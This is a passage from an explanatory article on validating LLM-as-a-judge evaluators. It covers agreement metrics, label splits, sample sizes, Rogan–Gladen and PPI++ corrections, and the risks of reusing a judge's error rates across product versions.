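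Husain and Shankar still want a person to read some of the disagreements first, because better wording can't fix every cause. If the judge isn't given the customer's columns, rewording its prompt won't supply them. Bad labels are worse, because optimising against them can raise agreement while making the judge less accurate. If Carter had passed several ungrouped queries by mistake, an optimiser would be rewarded for a prompt that passed them too. An optimiser also works only on the failures in its labels, so it can't discover new ones.

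Cost also matters because tuning may take hundreds or thousands of evaluations. Husain and Shankar suggest that a fast, cheap classifier can reduce it, provided the team validates the classifier against human labels, as it would any other judge.

### Anthropic's eval plugin

Coding agents can now attempt almost the whole process. In *Claude's new auto eval tool*, Husain (2026) explains where he thinks one went wrong. In September 2026, he and the developer Isaac Flath tried Anthropic's new eval-building plugin on conversations from an apartment-leasing assistant.

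Claude first suggested several possible failures and asked them to choose one to turn into an eval. They hadn't read the conversations yet, so they couldn't tell whether the recommended choice, breaking the rules for transferring calls, was a real or important problem. They accepted it because they thought a typical user would.

Claude then asked them to skim a long text file and report any wrong labels in a separate chat. Later it showed them total label counts and asked whether they would have scored any case differently, which they couldn't answer without seeing the cases. Husain thought a coding agent should have built a review screen from the start, and Claude built one when asked.

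The resulting grader combined four checks on how the assistant transferred a call:

- It asked the caller to confirm exactly once.
- It said nothing between the caller's consent and the transfer.
- It said nothing during or after the transfer.
- It never described its tools aloud, for example by saying that it was "triggering" a transfer.

When a call should have been transferred, it passed only if it met all four conditions. Husain would have used a judge for the first condition and code for the other three.

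In *AI Evals*, Husain and Shankar recommend reporting an overall figure, the share of examples that pass every check, as long as readers can also see the result of each check. Combining the checks inside the grader is a mistake because a person validating it can't easily tell which of the four is unreliable.

The plugin did much better at finding problems. It found faults that other automated approaches had missed in handoffs to humans, formatting and voice conversations. Husain called this the strongest performance he had seen from a tool that searches in roughly one pass. He still held off using it, partly because he was happy with the instructions he and Shankar had written. Having co-written those instructions, he has an interest in the comparison, and he tested the plugin on only one product. The plugin's developer told Husain he would update it in response to the criticism.

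This result weakens the case that people must find failures themselves. If agents keep getting better at finding them, the more lasting reason for people to read traces is to decide which failures matter, which depends on what the product is for and what its users will tolerate.

### The judge as a "hack"

Honeycomb's experience gives some support to Husain's view that the judge is a "hack" and that the value comes from looking at the data. On the podcast, Carter describes how the team improved Query Assistant in 2023, when it measured only whether queries would run. The team put requests, outputs and errors in a table and grouped them, and within about three minutes Carter could see what kinds of errors were occurring. One common error was a query that tried to count distinct values in two columns when Honeycomb allowed only one. The team knew each column's type, so it added code to pick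 a suitable one. It also logged every repair to learn whether the error was common enough to justify changing the prompt. Carter says programmatic fixes like this, which didn't require a judge, eliminated a tremendous number of errors.

Those failures were easy to find because Honeycomb's software rejected the queries. The query for the slowest trace produced a plausible chart and no error, so someone who knew the query language had to read the query to find the mistake. Fitting the judge to Carter's judgments gave him a reason to read queries every few days and write down what he thought of them. A team that already reads its outputs this carefully doesn't need to build a judge for that reason.

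A team may still want the judge to measure quality repeatedly, since few experts could grade a table of 250 interactions like Husain's after every change to the product.

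## Measuring how well the judge agrees with the expert

Raw agreement is the share of outputs on which the judge and the expert give the same verdict. It can be misleading when good outputs greatly outnumber bad ones. If the expert passes 90 of 100 outputs and the judge passes all 100, they agree 90% of the time, even though the judge missed all 10 failures.

Two rates measure how often the judge agrees with the expert on passes and on failures. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of the outputs the expert passed that the judge also passed. The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of the outputs the expert failed that the judge also failed. A judge that passes everything has a TPR of 100% and a TNR of 0%.

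Husain relied on raw agreement at Honeycomb because good and bad queries were about evenly split. Even then, raw agreement can hide a difference between how often the judge agrees with the expert on good queries and how often it agrees on bad ones. An overall agreement of 90% could mean 90% on both, or 100% on good queries and 80% on bad ones.

Husain recommended precision and recall in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation* for data with unequal numbers of passes and failures. Recall is the share of real failures the judge catches, and precision is the share of its fail verdicts that are right. These metrics work well if the team calculates them for failures. If the team calculates them for passes and 90% of the outputs deserve to pass, a judge that passes everything has 100% recall and 90% precision. By 2026 Husain and Shankar had switched to the true positive rate (TPR) and true negative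 rate (TNR), which cover both classes.

Their two current guides define TPR and TNR in opposite ways. In *AI Evals*, "positive" means an error, so a judge that catches eight of ten failures has a TPR of 80%. In their instructions for coding agents, which SkillsMP's *Validate Evaluator* reproduces, "positive" means a pass, so the same judge has a TNR of 80%. The rates below follow the second convention.

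### How far to trust a fail verdict

The value of a fail verdict depends on how common failures are as well as on the judge. The validation instructions include an example judge with a TPR of 92% and a TNR of 88%. If it grades 1,000 outputs and half are bad, it fails 440 of the bad ones and 40 of the good ones, so about 92% of its fail verdicts are right. The same judge does much worse when failures are rare:

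| Bad outputs per 1,000 | Raw agreement | Bad outputs caught | Good outputs failed | Fail verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 90.0% | 440 | 40 | 92% |
| 100 | 91.6% | 88 | 72 | 55% |
| 20 | 91.9% | 18 | 78 | 18% |

Raw agreement goes up slightly as the fail verdicts become less reliable.

This makes it hard to set one target for every judge. The validation instructions set a target of more than 90% on both rates and a minimum of 80%. *AI Evals* gives no fixed figure and recommends choosing targets based on how serious missed failures and false alarms would be.

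The second approach seems better, especially for rare failures. With 20 bad outputs in 1,000, a judge at the 80% minimum on both rates would catch 16 of them and wrongly fail 196 good ones. At three minutes each, reading all 212 would take more than ten hours, which might be worth it if the failures were medicines sent to the wrong address. Even this judge is a useful filter, since reading 212 outputs at random would turn up only about four failures. But its individual fail verdicts shouldn't be treated as findings, because most of them would be wrong.

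### Dividing the labels

Husain and Shankar divide the expert's labelled outputs into three sets:

- **Training set (10–20%):** examples the team may put in the judge's prompt.
- **Development set (40–45%):** examples the team uses repeatedly to compare the judge with the expert and revise the prompt.
- **Test set (40–45%):** examples the team sets aside and uses once, after the prompt is final.

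The judge's prompt must not include development or test examples, because the judge could simply repeat the expert's verdicts on them. The validation instructions also limit the prompt's examples to clear-cut cases. This conflicts with Husain and Shankar's own advice on writing judge prompts, where they call borderline examples the most valuable. A team can try both kinds and compare the results on the development set.

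After each run on the development set, someone reads every case where the judge and the expert disagreed. If the judge passes outputs that the expert failed, it is too lenient, and the team can tighten the definition of a fail or add an example of the case it missed. If it fails outputs that the expert passed, the definition of a pass probably needs work. If agreement is low on both passes and fails, Husain and Shankar suggest a more capable model. If agreement on both stops improving just below the target, they suggest splitting the criterion into smaller checks.

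The expert's labels are sometimes wrong, and it makes sense to correct them. But a team that rechecks only the disagreements will find only the mistakes that count against the judge, and will miss cases where the judge and expert made the same mistake. Rechecking a few agreements as well would give a fairer result.

#### Overfitting

Each revision based on the development set fits the judge more closely to those examples. After enough rounds, the judge may do well on them but poorly on new outputs. This overfitting can happen even if no development example appears in the prompt.

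A prompt can score well on the development set by chance. Suppose a team tries ten prompts, each of which would catch 80% of failures in the long run, on a development set with 20 failures. Each prompt has a 21% chance of catching at least 18 of them (90%). If the results were independent, there would be a 90% chance that at least one of the ten prompts did this well. The chance is lower because the prompts are tested on the same examples and tend to make the same mistakes, but the best score will still usually overstate how good that prompt is. Choosing between models or automatically tuning a prompt on the development set has the same effect.

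The test set corrects for this only if the team uses it once. If the team revises the prompt after a disappointing result, the test examples have influenced the judge, so the next final check needs new ones.

### How many labels the measurement needs

The validation instructions recommend about 100 labels for each failure type, half passes and half fails. Their sample code puts 15 in the training set, 45 in the development set and 40 in the test set, which leaves 20 failures for measuring the final TNR.

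That is very few. The 95% margin of error for a rate is roughly

1.96 × √[rate × (1 − rate) / number of cases]

A measured TNR of 90% has a margin of error of 13 points either way with 20 failures and 8 points with 50. A judge whose real TNR is 80% has a 21% chance of scoring at least 90% on 20 failures, and a 5% chance on 50. With 20 failures, a team can't reliably tell a judge that meets the 90% target from one that barely meets the 80% minimum.

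*AI Evals* recommends 30 to 50 passes and 30 to 50 fails in *both* the development and test sets. The validation instructions give the same range for the two sets combined, so they ask for about half as much evidence. The larger requirement works out as follows:

| Cases of each class in each set | Development and test labels | Total, with 10–20% for training |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 120 | 133–150 |
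| 40 | 160 | 178–200 |
| 50 | 200 | 222–250 |

Within the overall range of 100 to 200 labels, a team should therefore plan for nearer 200.

Finding the failures may take longer than labelling them. If one output in ten is bad, an expert would have to read about 1,000 random outputs to find 100 failures. Most teams will search for likely failures instead, and the way they search can distort the TNR. If they search with an early version of the judge, the test set will leave out the failures that version misses, and the TNR will overstate how well the final judge catches failures. User complaints, retries and unusually long conversations are safer sources because they don't depend on the judge, though each over-represents certain kinds of failure.

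### Correcting the pass rate

Teams often want to know what share of all outputs is good, and the judge's raw pass rate is usually a biased estimate. It includes the good outputs the judge passed and the bad ones it missed:

observed pass rate = true pass rate × TPR + (1 − true pass rate) × (1 − TNR)

Solving for the true pass rate gives

true pass rate = (observed pass rate + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

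This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. In the validation instructions' example, the judge with a TPR of 92% and a TNR of 88% passes 400 of 500 outputs. The corrected rate is (0.80 + 0.88 − 1) / (0.92 + 0.88 − 1) = 0.68 / 0.80, or 85%. At that rate, 425 of the outputs are good and 75 are bad, and the judge would pass 391 of the good ones and nine of the bad ones, which makes 400.

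The direction of the bias depends on the share of outputs that are good. This judge's raw pass rate is correct when that share is 60%, too low above that and too high below it. The raw pass rate also understates every change in quality by a fifth. If a product improves from 50% to 90% good outputs, the judge's pass rate rises only from 52% to 84%.

#### Which error matters more

Small errors in the two measured rates affect the corrected figure by these amounts:

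- An error in TPR × true pass rate / (TPR + TNR − 1)
- An error in TNR × (1 − true pass rate) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

When most of a product's outputs are good, an error in TPR therefore changes the corrected pass rate far more than an error in TNR. If the example judge's real TPR were 87%, the corrected pass rate would be 91% instead of 85%. If its real TNR were five points lower, the corrected rate would fall by only one point.

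For most products, improving TPR narrows the uncertainty more than improving TNR, but only because most outputs are good. For a product that fails most of the time, improving TNR would narrow it more. The validation instructions wrongly attribute TPR's larger effect to the formula dividing by TPR. The formula divides by TPR + TNR − 1, in which the two rates count equally.

#### The uncertainty that remains

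*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives a variance formula that combines the uncertainty from the judged outputs with the uncertainty from the expert's labels. By this formula, the corrected 85% has a margin of about 14 points either way if the test set contains 20 passes and 20 fails, and about 9 points if it contains 50 of each.

Even running the judge on an unlimited number of outputs would shrink the first margin only to 13 points, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from measuring TPR on 20 good outputs. Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing a fixed number of labels would make about 31 of the 40 test cases passes and only nine fails. Nine fails would give a poor measure of how well the judge catches failures, so a team has to decide whether that measure matters more than a narrower margin.

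Husain and Shankar's course provides a Python library for these calculations, *judgy*, which is available on PyPI. It estimates the uncertainty in the corrected rate by bootstrapping. It resamples the labels at random many times, recalculates the rate each time, and measures how much the rate varies.

Lee and colleagues mention that about 200 labels can produce an interval less than ten points wide in total. But their example is unusually favourable because its corrected pass rate is zero, so the interval can't extend any lower. For the judge above, an interval that narrow would take about 270 evenly split test labels, even with unlimited judged outputs.

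#### Using the expert's labels directly

A team with this many expert labels could skip the judge and report the share of a random sample that the expert passed. Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected judge gives a more precise estimate. If TPR and TNR are equal, both must be above about 85% for the judge's estimate to ever be more precise. When both are 90%, it is more precise only if the true pass rate is between 17% and 83%. A judge at the 80% minimum can still help people find failures, but its corrected pass rate is less precise than the expert's labels alone.

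Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, studied methods that make better use of both. One of them, PPI++ (a form of "prediction-powered inference"), starts from the expert's pass rate on a random sample and adjusts it:

estimate = expert's pass rate on the sample + λ × (judge's pass rate on other outputs − judge's pass rate on the sample)

Suppose the expert passes 82% of the sample, while the judge passes 77% of the sample and 80% of everything else. The sample was probably a little harder than usual, so the estimate should be a little higher than 82%. The increase is the judge's 3-point difference multiplied by λ, which depends on how closely the judge tracks the expert. For the example judge, λ is about 0.64, which gives an estimate of 84%. For a useless judge, λ is close to zero, so the estimate stays close to the expert's 82%.

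With 100 random labels, unlimited judged outputs and a true pass rate of 85%, the margins for the example judge would be about 7.0 points using the expert alone, 6.9 using Rogan–Gladen and 4.9 using PPI++. Chen and colleagues found a much larger gap between Rogan–Gladen and PPI++ on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers. PPI++ and similar methods gave intervals about a third as wide as Rogan–Gladen's. The judges in that test were weak, with TPR and TNR summing to between 1.14 and 1.46, and Rogan–Gladen does worst with weak judges.

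PPI++ needs labels from a random sample, so without adjustment it is unsuitable for the set Husain and Shankar advise teams to build, which is deliberately half passes and half fails. On such a set, unadjusted PPI++ would estimate the example product's pass rate at around 70% instead of 85%. Rogan–Gladen still works because it uses only TPR and TNR, which need not change with the mix of good and bad outputs. The simplest solution is to keep a balanced set for testing the judge and a separate random sample for estimating the pass rate.

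### Comparing two versions of a product

Product teams probably use judges most often to find out whether a change has helped. A team that measures the judge's TPR and TNR once and uses them to correct the results for every later version of the product is assuming that the judge's error rates stay the same.

Fiedler (2026) tested the assumption in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, using multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered each question and gave their reasoning. Two other models then judged whether the reasoning led to the correct answer, without seeing the chosen answer. Because the benchmark has an answer key, Fiedler could compare every estimate with the truth.

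On biology, Gemma was right 76.6% of the time and Qwen 71.8%, a lead of 4.8 points for Gemma. Fiedler treated Qwen as the existing system, with labels already available, and Gemma as its challenger. These are the estimates of Gemma's lead in points, with 95% intervals:

| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pass rates | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
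| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

The raw results ranked the wrong model higher, and correcting them with Qwen's error rates made the error much larger. Mistral Large passed 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. Applying one set of error rates to both systems divides the raw difference by TPR + TNR − 1, where TPR and TNR are the judge's true positive and true negative rates. This divisor was 0.38 for Mistral Large on Qwen's answers, so the correction multiplied a difference that was already in the wrong direction by about 2.6. PPI++ ranked the right model higher but overestimated its lead, and with Mistral Large as the judge, its interval did not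 contain the true value.

Both judges were far below Husain and Shankar's minimum, with TNRs between 35% and 55%, so a validated product judge should have smaller errors. It can still make the worse version look better when the difference is small. Suppose the shop assistant's current version is good 85% of the time, and the example judge measures it correctly. A new version is good 88% of the time but writes shorter replies, and the judge passes only 86% of its good ones instead of 92%. The new version's observed pass rate would be 77%, and correcting it with the old error rates would give 81%. An improvement of three points would then look like a decline of nearly four, even though the judge meets the 80% minimum on both versions.

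Fiedler recommends measuring TPR + TNR − 1 for each system and checking whether it differs between them. A clear difference is a good reason not to use the same error rates for both systems, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that sharing them is safe. On mathematics questions, where the two models were almost tied, neither judge showed a clear difference, yet correcting with shared error rates still put Gemma significantly behind. With 50 good outputs from each version of the shop assistant, the margin of error on the difference in TPR would be about 12 points, twice the shift that reversed the result.

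When two versions of the system perform similarly, the team needs expert labels on both to choose between them. It can run the same randomly chosen requests through each version and have the expert grade the replies without knowing which version produced them. If the expert's grades don't show which version is better, a judge corrected with old labels is unlikely to.

### When to measure again

In 2024, Husain advised repeating the human review at intervals and after important changes, but left the timing to the team's judgment. The validation instructions give more specific advice about the judge. They recommend validating it again after a change to its prompt or model, and specifying the exact model version because the provider may otherwise update the model without notice.

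Fiedler's results are a reason to treat product changes the same way. A new tone, answer length or underlying model in the product can change the judge's error rates even if the judge itself stays the same.

The validation instructions also suggest validating again if the confidence interval for production results widens unexpectedly, but this is an unreliable warning sign on its own. The interval uses the TPR and TNR from the old test set, so it can stay narrow while the judge becomes less accurate. Detecting that drop in accuracy requires new expert labels.

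*AI Evals* recommends reviewing at least 100 new traces in each cycle of error analysis, typically every two to four weeks. The team can use the same review to check the judge if it draws some of the traces at random and the expert grades them before seeing the judge's verdicts. At a 15% failure rate, 100 random traces would include about 85 passes and 15 fails. That is enough to detect a large fall in TPR but not a modest fall in TNR. To measure TNR, the team can pool the failures from several cycles, as long as neither the judge nor the product has changed much between them.
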